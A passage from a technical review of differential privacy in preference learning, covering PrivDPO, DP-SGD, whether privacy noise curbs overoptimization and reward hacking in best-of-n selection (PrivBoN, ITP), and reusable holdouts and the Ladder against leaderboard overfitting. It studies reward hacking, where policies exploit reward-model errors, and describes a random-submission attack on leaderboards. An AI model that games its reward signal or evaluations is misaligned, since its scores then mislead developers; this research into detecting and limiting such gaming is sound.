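Jiang and colleagues had four times as much data and found a much smaller loss in performance. At ε = 1, their method, PrivDPO, lost between 1.2 and 2.7 points of accuracy on three models of about 3 billion parameters. They also used GPT-4.1 to compare answers from PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 with answers from ordinary DPO. Across three datasets and three models, PrivDPO's answer won between 40% and 50% of the time. They ran most of these experiments with a single random seed.

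PrivDPO works on the gradients. In DPO, a comparison's gradient is a direction v, which depends only on the texts, multiplied by a number ψ between 0 and 1 that is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Reversing the label changes ψ to ψ − 1 and leaves v alone. The label therefore affects one number, so it is enough to randomize that number instead of adding noise to billions of parameters:

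- with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), use ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1);
- otherwise, use ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1 the two values are ψ + 0.58, with probability 73%, and ψ − 1.58, with probability 27%. Their probability-weighted average is exactly ψ. A few lines of algebra show that this method gives the same updates as flipping the labels and then using the standard unbiased correction for a known flip rate, although Jiang and colleagues present it as an alternative to flipping labels. Their comparison between PrivDPO and uncorrected flips therefore measures how much the correction helps.

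DP-SGD did far worse on a whole network. Jiang and colleagues applied it to DPO on Qwen2.5-3B and got only 55% accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, even at ε = 16, and training took six times as long. Cho and Sun froze their network, trained only a linear layer on top, and got about 59% on the same dataset at ε = 0.5. Their accuracy barely rises as ε grows, which suggests that the frozen features limit accuracy, rather than the noise.

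Poor tuning may partly explain the failure on the whole network. Jiang and colleagues report trying several clipping thresholds for DP-SGD, but they used the same very small learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, in all their experiments. The survey study used a learning rate 50 times higher for DP-SGD than for its other private methods, because clipping and noise would otherwise have suppressed the updates. Even so, its best DP-SGD result was an error of 0.145 at an ε of 513, which is too large to give meaningful privacy protection.

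The survey result in the table is less impressive than it looks. At ε = 16, the expected number of labels changed by randomized response is about 0.0005 out of 1,500, so the "private" model trained on the same labels as the non-private one. The small difference in error is presumably due to variation between runs. Some private runs on Llama-3.1-8B also slightly beat the non-private baseline. The paper suggests that noise may have helped the model generalize, but also that the result may be due to using a single random seed.

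The survey study's privacy budget has another problem. The dataset contains 20 rewordings of each of 94 questions, all with the same true label. If the study flipped their labels independently, as its description of randomized response implies, a model can average out the flips, and the budget for the underlying answer would be 20ε.

### Protecting everything one user said

If a developer uses randomized response to protect a user who contributes m labels, a total privacy budget of ε leaves only ε/m for each label. In Zhang and colleagues' summarization experiment, m is 50, so a total ε of 8 leaves 0.16 per label, and 46% of the labels are flipped. The 90,000 records then carry about as much information as 570 unrandomized ones, or about 80 if the total ε is 3. Extra labels from the same users make the estimate worse, because the smaller budget per label adds more noise than the extra labels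 can offset.

Zhang and colleagues' own method averages over each user's records before adding noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of users and compute the average gradient of each user's records.
2. Count how many pairs of users have average gradients within a distance τ of each other, and stop training if a noisy version of this count is too low.
3. Remove users whose gradients are far from most of the others.
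4. Average the remaining gradients and add noise in proportion to τ.

Averages over more records vary less, so τ and the noise can both shrink like 1/√m. Ordinary clipping adds noise in proportion to a fixed limit, regardless of how closely the users agree. In the summarization experiment with 50 records per user, the effective noise at ε = 8 was 0.19, compared with 0.75 for DP-SGD with per-user clipping. At ε = 1 the advantage disappeared, and the effective noise was 2.43, compared with 2.40 for DP-SGD.

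At ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred the starting model's summaries to those of each private policy more than half the time. The best private method's win rate against the starting model was 39% at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. Since a privacy budget of 8 hardly restricts what a model can learn from a user, no budget tested in this experiment both protected users well and improved the policy.

### Less memorization, but no better answers

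Jiang and colleagues also measured how much their policies memorized. An attacker sees a prompt and two responses and guesses from the model's scores which one the person preferred. Some guesses succeed because the better answer is obvious, so the researchers calculate the attacker's gain in success rate over the same attack on the original pretrained model. The memorization advantage is the gain on training comparisons minus the gain on test comparisons, which makes it a kind of generalization gap.

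Ordinary DPO had a memorization advantage of 9.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF, 7.4 on a summarization dataset and 9.6 on UltraFeedback. With PrivDPO at ε = 1, the advantages were 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. These are far below the theoretical limit, since label privacy at ε = 1 guarantees only that the gap between the recorded choices and new choices about the same responses is at most 46 points. The cause of the reduction is not entirely clear. Before DPO, the non-private pipeline fine-tuned the model on preferred responses only, while the private one used both responses equally, so some of the memorization may come from that earlier stage.

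Reducing memorization did not improve performance on fresh data, which matters more for overfitting. PrivDPO had almost no memorization advantage, yet its accuracy on test comparisons was slightly lower than that of ordinary DPO, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers slightly worse. The optimized policies generated these answers themselves, so if memorization had badly distorted ordinary DPO's answers, PrivDPO should have won. On UltraFeedback at ε = 0.5, two noisier variants memorized even less than PrivDPO, with advantages of about 0.1 points against 0.9, but GPT-4.1 preferred PrivDPO's answers to theirs 55–58% of the time.

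This evidence covers only one pass through the comparisons and one strength of optimization. In principle, memorization could be harmless under those conditions but harmful when a policy moves farther from its starting point.

### Does overoptimization fall?

None of the five studies plots true reward against proxy reward, which is how Gao and colleagues showed overoptimization. Most report accuracy on fixed test responses or a win rate at the end of training, and neither measure can show whether a private reward model withstands more optimization than an ordinary one.

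Zhang and colleagues' other experiment comes closest. They trained policies to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, using a small sentiment classifier with a retrained last layer as the private reward model. Every ten steps, they recorded the policy's KL divergence and scored its continuations with a separate, larger sentiment classifier, which they treated as the ground truth. The reward they report is the larger classifier's score, not the one the policy was trained to maximize.

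At the same KL divergence, every private method had a higher true reward at ε = 8 than at ε = 3. If a smaller ε protected the policy from overoptimization, the true reward should be higher at ε = 3 once the KL divergence is large, and Zhang and colleagues report no such reversal. But the reward model probably had little opportunity to overfit, because it learned only one layer from 25,000 records and its frozen features already suited the task.

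Their summarization result is more worrying. At ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred the starting model's summaries to those of the policies trained from it against private reward models, so this training had made the summaries worse. Without measurements during training, we can't tell whether lighter optimization would have improved them at first. The obvious explanation is that the noise added errors to the reward models, and the policies learned to write summaries that the reward models wrongly scored highly.

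Cho and Sun's simulations, in which the true reward is known, show how optimization amplifies such errors. With seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, their method's shortfall rose from 0.024 at β = 2 to about 0.043 at β = 1 and 0.070 at β = 0.5. Weaker KL penalties change the target as well as the policy, so these numbers do not trace an overoptimization curve. Still, at β = 0.5 with 100 comparisons, the shortfall was 0.323, nearly twice that of private DPO, which Cho and Sun attribute to amplified errors in the reward model. With 1,000 comparisons, their method's shortfall was smaller than private DPO's.

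Adding the noise to the policy's own training can leave the policy much worse than it started. In the same simulations at β = 2, private DPO had 4.8 times the reference policy's shortfall, while the method with a private reward model had 0.43 times. Private DPO's result didn't come from exploiting a separate reward model, because DPO doesn't train one.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* includes a control experiment that separates the effect of clipping and noise from the rest of a private training method. The method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. At ε = 8, clipping and noise alone neither helped nor harmed. This is weak evidence about overoptimization, because the privacy guarantee covered prompts and the rewards came from an automatic checker. The policy therefore had no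 reward model trained on human comparisons to exploit.

An additional test in the survey study gives a hint that noise can reduce overconfidence. The models predicted how people in different countries answer multiple-choice questions. With large privacy budgets, they gave their top answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.58 in the target distributions. With strong privacy, the average fell below 0.51, so the noise flattened the predictions too much. Randomized response scored 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5 for similarity to the human answers, where 1 is perfect, while training without privacy scored 0.843.

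Existing experimental methods could test the hypothesis directly. Researchers could draw noisy labels from a gold model, train reward models on them for several passes with and without DP-SGD, and record the gold reward as a policy optimizes against each reward model. They should include early stopping without noise as a control, because clipping and short training may account for any benefit.

### Flipped labels and reward hacking

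The evidence about flipped labels is better, though it comes from experiments that were not designed to study privacy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) reports that reward hacking was more pronounced when 25% of the preference labels were flipped, and also when the reward model had less data. Coste and colleagues' experiments with 25% of the comparisons mislabelled also suggest that flipped labels make reward hacking worse.

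Flipping each label with 25% probability is randomized response at ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Training on such labels gives a privacy guarantee that many researchers would call strong, but it also makes the reward model easier to exploit. The effect of flipping labels is closely related to that of having less data, since labels with 25% flips are at most as useful as a quarter as many correct ones.

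Khalaf and colleagues' result might be less discouraging if it came from training on flipped labels without correcting for the flip rate. Suppose people choose one response over another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 points. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the recorded share falls to 69%, and an uncorrected reward model learns a difference of only 0.8. Correction restores the 2 points but also enlarges the errors, so a response that was overrated by chance remains overrated.

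Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching them all barely changes that order. In reinforcement learning, correction could increase the damage at a given β. An uncorrected model's smaller differences in reward have the same effect as a larger KL penalty, and correction removes this accidental restraint on the policy.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that correction improves accuracy in trained networks. At ε = 1, it raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by 1.0 to 3.3 points for the three smaller models. At ε = 0.5, it added 9.7 points for a model with 32 billion parameters. Some of this gain may come from larger training steps. At the start of training at ε = 0.5, corrected updates point in the same direction as uncorrected ones but are 4.1 times as large, and the researchers didn't tune the learning rate for each method. The optimizer should cancel much of that difference,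 but perhaps not all. Nobody has measured whether correction reduces reward hacking.

Correcting for the flip rate can't help when a pattern rests on a single comparison, because it doesn't change which answer the record shows winning. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the worse answer C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison with A, and if it wins, the policy always gives C. With 25% of labels flipped, the chance that the record shows C winning rises to 38%. At ε = 0.1 it is 49%. The person's real choice then has little influence, as privacy requires, but the recorded label affects the policy as much as before and is more likely to be wrong.

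Central privacy can avoid this. If a developer scores each answer by its wins minus its losses, as a single training step does, and adds enough Laplace noise to protect any one comparison at ε = 0.1, C would come out ahead in fewer than one run in 10,000. Without the noise, C would never come out ahead, so the scoring method protects against the misleading comparison, and the noise makes that protection slightly less reliable.

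## Does privacy noise at the moment of choosing a response prevent reward hacking?

Randomized response and DP-SGD add noise before or during training. A developer can instead leave the reward model unchanged and add noise to its scores when choosing a response. *Privacy Without Regret*, by Ishi Jain, Nandini Bhattad and Sayak Ray Chowdhury, claims that this step provides privacy and prevents reward hacking. The paper argues that privacy involves no tradeoff above a certain privacy budget, because a developer would want at least as much noise as privacy requires even if privacy were not a concern.

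### How noisy scores act like a KL penalty

The method, PrivBoN, draws n responses from the reference policy, adds independent random noise to each proxy reward, and returns the response with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail. Its scale is σ = 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity of the scores to a single training comparison.

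To see what this does, convert each noisy score into e^(−score/σ), so that the highest score becomes the smallest number. With Gumbel noise, each of these numbers behaves like the time until a randomly timed alarm rings, and the alarm for a response with proxy reward r rings at rate e^(r/σ). The chance that a particular alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. PrivBoN therefore picks response k with probability

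e^(r_k/σ) / (e^(r_1/σ) + … + e^(r_n/σ))

This is the softmax formula. At σ = 0.25, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, and one that scores 1 point higher is 55 times as likely.

Choosing with these probabilities is also called the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy that Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. Changing one comparison moves each score by at most Δ, so the numerator and denominator of each probability each change by a factor of at most e^(Δ/σ) = e^(ε/2). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Drawing the responses uses no preference data, so the returned response is ε-private with δ = 0, whatever n is.

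As n grows, the denominator divided by n approaches the average of e^(r/σ) under the reference policy. In that limit, PrivBoN multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/σ), as does the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = σ, so σ sets both the privacy budget and the strength of the penalty.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced the same selection rule, without privacy, under the name "soft best-of-n". For proxy rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that the KL divergence between the ideal policy and soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2σ))/n. With 1,000 draws and σ = 0.25, this bound is 0.013. At σ = 0.025, the bound is too large to be useful for any practical n, and the rule behaves almost like ordinary best-of-n.

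### The threshold for "free" privacy

Jain and colleagues measure quality by regret, the shortfall in true reward from some better policy π*. It depends on the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses, s, and on the coverage coefficient of π*, C. Huang and colleagues proved that no selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √C × s, at least when C is 16 or more. For PrivBoN, the regret is at most of the order of

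σC + s²/σ + √C × s + a term that shrinks as n grows

The first term is the loss from choosing too randomly and wasting good scores. The second is overoptimization, which grows as the noise shrinks. The third has the same form as the lower bound, so no tuning can remove it. The first two balance at σ* = s/√C. Privacy requires σ to be at least 2Δ/ε, which is no more than σ* when

ε ≥ ε* = 2Δ√C/s

With s = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold ε* is about 0.8, and the paper concludes that privacy noise does no harm at any larger budget.

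This is true only if the developer adds more noise than privacy requires. A developer who adds just the required amount gets these bounds:

| ε | Required noise σ | Too random, σC | Overoptimization, s²/σ | Total with √C × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

At ε = 8, the overoptimization term is ten times as large as at the threshold. To limit it, the developer has to keep σ near 0.25, which gives ε = 0.8 even if that much privacy isn't needed. The right amount of noise depends on the reward model's error and the coverage coefficient C, and the privacy budget matters only when it is below ε*. The developer can't calculate ε* because, as Jain and colleagues point out, C is unknown in practice.

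Even the best total in the table is a weak guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with a coverage coefficient of 2 can beat the reference policy by at most one standard deviation of the true reward. Unless that standard deviation exceeds 1.5, drawing one response from the reference policy, with no selection at all, satisfies the same bound. The term that shrinks with n is also a problem, because the theorem requires roughly e^((R + s)/σ) draws, where R is the range of true rewards. For R = 5 and σ = 0.25, that is about two billion draws per prompt.

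### Which errors can the noise correct?

The theorem assumes that the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution, and its proof treats them as independent of the true reward. With such errors, a response with a higher proxy reward always has a higher expected true reward. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore maximizes expected true reward, and added noise can only lower it. The s²/σ term measures how much the reward model overrates the chosen responses, but in this setting overrating them doesn't make them bad choices. This overrating is the regressional version of Goodhart's law, under which the true reward never falls. The paper nevertheless predicts that with enough draws, best-of-n will fall below PrivBoN in true reward, which can't happen under these assumptions.

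Noise can help when a few responses have very large errors, as in the invented example with caveats. Four comparisons raised the score of caveat-stuffed answers by 2 points there, so at least one of them must have moved it by 0.5 or more. If Δ is 0.5, PrivBoN with unlimited draws gives these results:

| ε | Noise σ | Stuffed answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.6% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 1.74 |
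| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 35% | 1.65 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 97% | 1.03 |

Ordinary best-of-n with 1,000 draws had a true reward of 1.01. The noise prevents most of the reward hacking at ε = 2 and almost none at ε = 8. It also prevents hacking at ε = 0.1, but only because the choice is close to random. The formula for normal errors fails in this example. At ε = 8, s²/σ is 0.16, but the reward model overrates the chosen responses by 1.9 points on average.

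Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the overoptimization term can be much larger when errors are not normal, because the coverage coefficient of the softmax policy can grow exponentially with R/σ, but they maintain that a threshold for free privacy would still exist. This is doubtful given Huang and colleagues' remark that, for general errors, a KL-regularized policy can miss the √C × s rate whatever penalty the developer sets. PrivBoN approaches such a policy as n grows, so in those cases no noise scale would achieve the rate.

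The paper also compares how hacking gaps change as n grows. PrivBoN's gap levels off at s²/σ, while the gap for best-of-n keeps growing. The main text gives the growth rate as s/log n, which must be a misprint, because that quantity shrinks as n grows. The appendix derives the correct rate for the largest of n normal errors, s × √(log n). For s = 0.35 and 4,096 draws, the best-of-n gap is at most 1.4. PrivBoN's limit is 0.49 at ε = 0.8. At ε = 8 the limit is 4.9, which has no practical effect because best-of-n would need more than 10⁴² draws to reach a gap that large.

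### Softer selection without privacy noise

Huang and colleagues had already designed a selection method against reward hacking, called InferenceTimePessimism (ITP). It gives each response a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of regularization and λ is a threshold that makes the average weight 1. The algorithm draws n responses and uses their scores to find λ. It then considers responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

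ITP never chooses a response that scores below λ. Above λ, a response's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas softmax weights rise exponentially, so a rare response with an extreme score gains much less under ITP than under softmax. In the example with caveats, ITP with β = 0.5 gives stuffed answers 2% of the time and has a true reward of 1.98, while PrivBoN can't exceed about 1.90 at any noise level.

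ITP's regret bound looks like PrivBoN's with β in place of σ, but it holds for any errors of the given average size. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the bound requires about R/β draws, or 20 when R = 5 and β = 0.25. Further draws don't weaken the guarantee, although actual performance can still decline if it starts out better than the bound. Best-of-n's regret, by contrast, can grow like √n × s. Even with the ideal n, its worst-case regret falls only in proportion to s^(2/3) as the reward model improves, while ITP's falls in proportion to s.

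Jain and colleagues build their second method, PrivITP, on this algorithm. They add Gaussian noise wherever it uses the scores: once to λ, and then to the score of each newly drawn response it considers. One comparison can move λ by at most Δ, because it can't move any of the scores by more than that. The developer can now set β to limit reward hacking and σ to provide privacy. With the best β, the regret is at most about

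3 × √(C × (s² + Rσ))

In this formula, noise only raises the bound. With s = 0.35, C = 2 and R = 5, a total noise level of 0.25 raises it from 1.5 to 5.0. In this theory, privacy noise does nothing more to prevent reward hacking once ITP has softened the selection.

### Tests on mathematics and chemistry questions

Jain and colleagues compared the methods on questions with known answers, so the true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. Three small language models supplied the responses, and four public reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored them. For each question, the researchers generated 10,000 responses and repeatedly drew samples of up to 4,096 from them.

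With Phi-3-Mini as the language model and Gemma-RM as the reward model, best-of-n's accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell as n increased, while its proxy reward kept climbing. The accuracy of PrivBoN and PrivITP did not fall. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy at 4,096 draws, for five of the 36 combinations:

| Language model, test, reward model | Best-of-n | PrivBoN | PrivITP | ITP |
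|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K, Oasst-RM | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU, Llama-RM | −12.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU, Armo-RM | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K, Llama-RM | 16.7 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU, Armo-RM | 23.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 15.7 |

In ten of the 36 combinations, best-of-n made the language model less accurate than using no selection. PrivBoN turned all ten losses into gains, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. In the other 26, where best-of-n had helped, PrivBoN scored lower than best-of-n 21 times. The noise protects against a bad reward model, but it can also remove much of the improvement when best-of-n helps. With Gemma-2-2B and Armo-RM on MMLU, it wiped out nearly all of a 23% gain.

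ITP protected against reward hacking better than PrivBoN in 34 of the 36 combinations and better than PrivITP in 32, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. If the noise prevented reward hacking, removing it from PrivITP, which gives ITP, should have made the results worse.

The table's largest recovery from reward hacking is also its least certain result. Huang and colleagues, whose set-up the experiment follows, tested best-of-n with Phi-3-Mini and Llama-RM on the same parts of MMLU and found a gain of 25.4%, using twice as many draws as the newer experiment. Their ITP gained 24.5%, compared with 4.7% in the newer experiment. Neither paper explains the disagreement. On GSM8K with Oasst-RM, the two papers report similar losses for best-of-n, 5.6% and 5.2%.

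Jain and colleagues tried several noise scales on held-out questions and kept the most accurate one, so their experiments don't test whether the privacy budget supplies the right amount of noise. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate scale, as the theory predicts. But finding that peak requires true rewards, which a developer with only human comparisons doesn't have.

Their one test on open-ended requests is closer to ordinary use of a reward model. It used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with a separate 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. Best-of-n showed no reward hacking up to 4,096 draws, so there was none for the noise to prevent. With Llama-RM, best-of-n's responses beat the reference policy's 93.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for PrivBoN and 90.9% for PrivITP. Standard errors were about 2 points. The noise probably lowered the win rate by a few points.

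### Less influence or softer selection?

PrivBoN could in principle reduce reward hacking by limiting how much any one comparison can affect which response is chosen, or by choosing less greedily. The evidence favours the second explanation.

PrivBoN uses only the scores. If thousands of annotators had preferred caveats and produced the same 2-point bonus, the table for the invented example would have the same true reward at each σ. The noise would therefore work equally well against a shared bias, which a cap on single comparisons can't remove. But privacy would require much less noise. If 4,000 comparisons had each added 0.0005 points to the bonus and Δ were also 0.0005, a budget of ε = 2 would require a σ of only 0.0005, and PrivBoN with enough draws would nearly always return a stuffed answer. As a dataset grows, single comparisons usually matter less, so privacy requires less noise,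 but the errors from shared preferences or an unsuitable starting model remain.

Ordinary RLHF already provides this sort of privacy. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling from a KL-regularized policy is private without added noise, because the sampling is already random. By the same calculation as for PrivBoN, one response from the ideal policy has a privacy budget of 2Δ/β. Stiennon and colleagues saw overoptimization despite using KL penalties, so a privacy guarantee for each response evidently doesn't rule it out.

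Other researchers have obtained the benefit without aiming for privacy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested soft best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter model and a language model as the judge, and reported that smoothing reduced the damage from overoptimization. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) treat the softmax temperature, which plays the role of σ, as a way to hedge against errors in the proxy. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n.

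Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the temperature at which proxy reward and true reward are no longer correlated among the selected responses. At that point, raising the proxy reward further no longer raises the true reward. They also tried soft best-of-n on reward models trained with 25% of the labels flipped. It avoided the fall in true reward, though when a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was to ignore it and return a response without selection. HedgeTune doesn't need to know the sensitivity, but it does need a sample of true rewards for calibration, perhaps from a stronger model acting as judge.

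### How much privacy does the noise buy?

The worked example assumes a sensitivity of 0.1 because nobody knows a useful bound for a neural reward model. Jain and colleagues therefore set Δ to the whole range of the reward model's scores in their own privacy calculations. This is safe, but strong privacy then requires a lot of noise. With σ = 2 × range/ε, PrivBoN is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely to choose the highest-scoring response as the lowest-scoring one. At ε = 1 that factor is 1.6, so the reward model's scores have little effect on the choice.

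For Armo-RM on GSM8K, raising the noise scale from 0.1 to 1 lowers the privacy budget for each PrivBoN response from 7.8 to 0.78. Over the same range, PrivITP's budget falls from 47.5 to 3.85, with a δ of 0.01, which is far above one over the number of records in a typical preference dataset.

Each of these budgets covers one response, and the budgets add up, so a service that answers 1,000 prompts at ε = 0.8 has a total budget of 800. PrivITP can reduce this total because its privacy loss depends on how many responses it examines before accepting one. Jain and colleagues gave it a total budget of 50 on GSM8K, with at most 16 responses per question. Counting only the responses it examined let it answer about three times as many questions as worst-case accounting would have allowed. But a total budget of 50 gives no practical privacy protection, because it lets one comparison change the probability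 of an outcome by a factor of up to 5 × 10²¹.

Adding noise when choosing a response doesn't change the reward model, which keeps whatever it memorized. Each response also uses up more of the privacy budget, which doesn't happen with a privately trained reward model. Someone who sends the same prompt often enough can average out the noise and see which answers the reward model scores highest, including those with too many caveats.

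## Can privacy methods stop overfitting to benchmarks and leaderboards?

Developers test language models and reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and compare them on leaderboards, which rank models by score. A high score can mislead for at least three reasons. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. The developer may have tested many versions of a model and published only the one that scored best. Or the developer may have trained the model to suit the tastes of one leaderboard's voters. Training a reward model with differential privacy helps only against leaked questions, and only if they leaked into the comparisons used to train it. Applying differential privacy to the scores a benchmark releases can help when developers pick the best-scoring version. Neither measure stops a developer from learning the voters' tastes.

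### Test questions in the training data

Suppose a reward model has a 60% chance of ranking a certain test comparison correctly, and a copy of that comparison replaces an unrelated one in its training set. With pure differential privacy at ε = 0.1, the chance of a wrong ranking can fall by a factor of at most 1.11, so the chance of a correct one can't rise above 64%. Under group privacy, this protection weakens with each duplicate, and the limit rises to 85% with ten copies and 99.7% with 50.

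Duplicates are common in data from real users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Among 197,217 prompts that the site sent to one company's models between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% were repeats. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer who trains on one month's prompts will therefore have seen part of the next month's test.

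Removing exact copies of test questions before training does not reduce accuracy, so it makes sense to do that first. Differential privacy could still limit the effect of a single reworded copy that the filter misses. It does not limit the effect of test questions in the language model's pretraining data, because the guarantee covers only the preference comparisons.

### A test set that developers can reuse

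Choosing the highest-scoring of several model versions inflates the reported score, even if no test questions have leaked. Suppose 27 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent. On a test with 10,000 questions, luck moves each score by about half a percentage point, and the highest of the 27 scores will be about one point too high.

The inflation is much worse when a developer uses earlier scores to design the next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works like Smith's vote among random features. The attacker repeatedly submits random answers to a yes/no test and combines the answer sheets that scored at least 50%. With 1,000 submissions on 4,000 questions, the combined sheet should score about 61%.

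Adding noise to every released score works poorly. If the operator divides a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 among the 27 scores in the example, each score needs noise with an average size of 2.7 points. The highest noisy score would then be almost nine points too high, compared with one point when the operator adds no noise. A useful private method has to use its budget on far fewer answers.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, does this by checking the developer's own figures. The developer has full access to a training set but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. For a query such as "what share of comparisons does this reward model rank correctly?", Thresholdout works as follows:

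1. Compute the answer on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, blurred with random noise, return the training figure.
3. Otherwise return the holdout figure with a little noise, and deduct one from a budget of B corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

With a threshold of four points, if a reward model ranks 82% of the training comparisons and 80% of the holdout comparisons correctly, the developer receives the answer 82%. If it ranks 91% and 79% correctly, the developer receives an answer near 79% and uses one of the B allowed corrections. Only corrections use up privacy, so if the noise has scale σ and the holdout set has n records, the whole exchange is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn), however many queries pass the check. The transfer theorems then imply that the holdout averages stay close to the true ones.

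The paper tests this on data with random labels, so any classifier's true accuracy is 50%. An analyst has 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes. The analyst picks the 500 attributes that best predict the label on the training set, considering only those that the holdout set seems to confirm, and combines them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appears to be more than 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy stays within about four points of the true figure. In a second test, 20 attributes do predict the label, and the analyst still finds a good classifier using Thresholdout.

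The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. To guarantee errors below 0.1 with 95% probability for 1,000 queries and a budget of ten corrections, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout records. Collecting a new holdout set for every query would take only 530,000 records in total. The proof's constants are not intended for direct use, and the case for Thresholdout in practice rests on experiments like this one.

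### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where contestants submit answers to a test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They noticed that a leaderboard needs to show only each contestant's best result. The Ladder therefore releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

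With a step of one percentage point, a contestant might see this:

| Submission | Error on the hidden test | Must be below | Released error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | – | 31% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 29.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 29% | 30% |
| 5 | 28.4% | 29% | 28% |
| 6 | 33.0% | 27% | 28% |

The contestant can't tell that the fourth submission was better than the third, or that the sixth was much worse. An attacker who submits random answers learns very little from this leaderboard. Among 1,000 random submissions, only seven or eight will set a new record on average, whereas an ordinary leaderboard shows which 500 or so are better than chance.

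The Ladder adds no noise and is not differentially private. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of the leaderboard. With a step of one point, the released score can improve only about 100 times, so there are relatively few histories, and each leads the contestant to one particular next submission. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large error in the score of each of these submissions, and adding up these probabilities bounds the chance of a large error in any of them.

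For k submissions and a test of n questions, the Ladder keeps the error in the best score to at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard the error can reach the order of √(k/n), and no method can guarantee less than the order of √(log k/n). To keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability after 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's theorem requires about 43,000 test questions, whereas 530 would be enough if the contestant had fixed all the submissions in advance. For someone who only needs to know the best score, the Ladder's guarantee still requires far fewer questions than Thresholdout's.

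A practical version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, based on how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. Blum and Hardt ran the random-answers attack against it on a test with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard's score for the final submission was far too high, while the error in the Ladder's score was no larger than expected from the best of that many random guesses.

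Contestants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

### Reassuring results from the 2010s

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. They found little overfitting. Errors were slightly higher on the public part of the test set than on the hidden part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly.

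*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes two larger studies from 2019 with similar results. In one, researchers collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks, including ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy shifted on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test mostly did better on the new one too. The other, a review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards.

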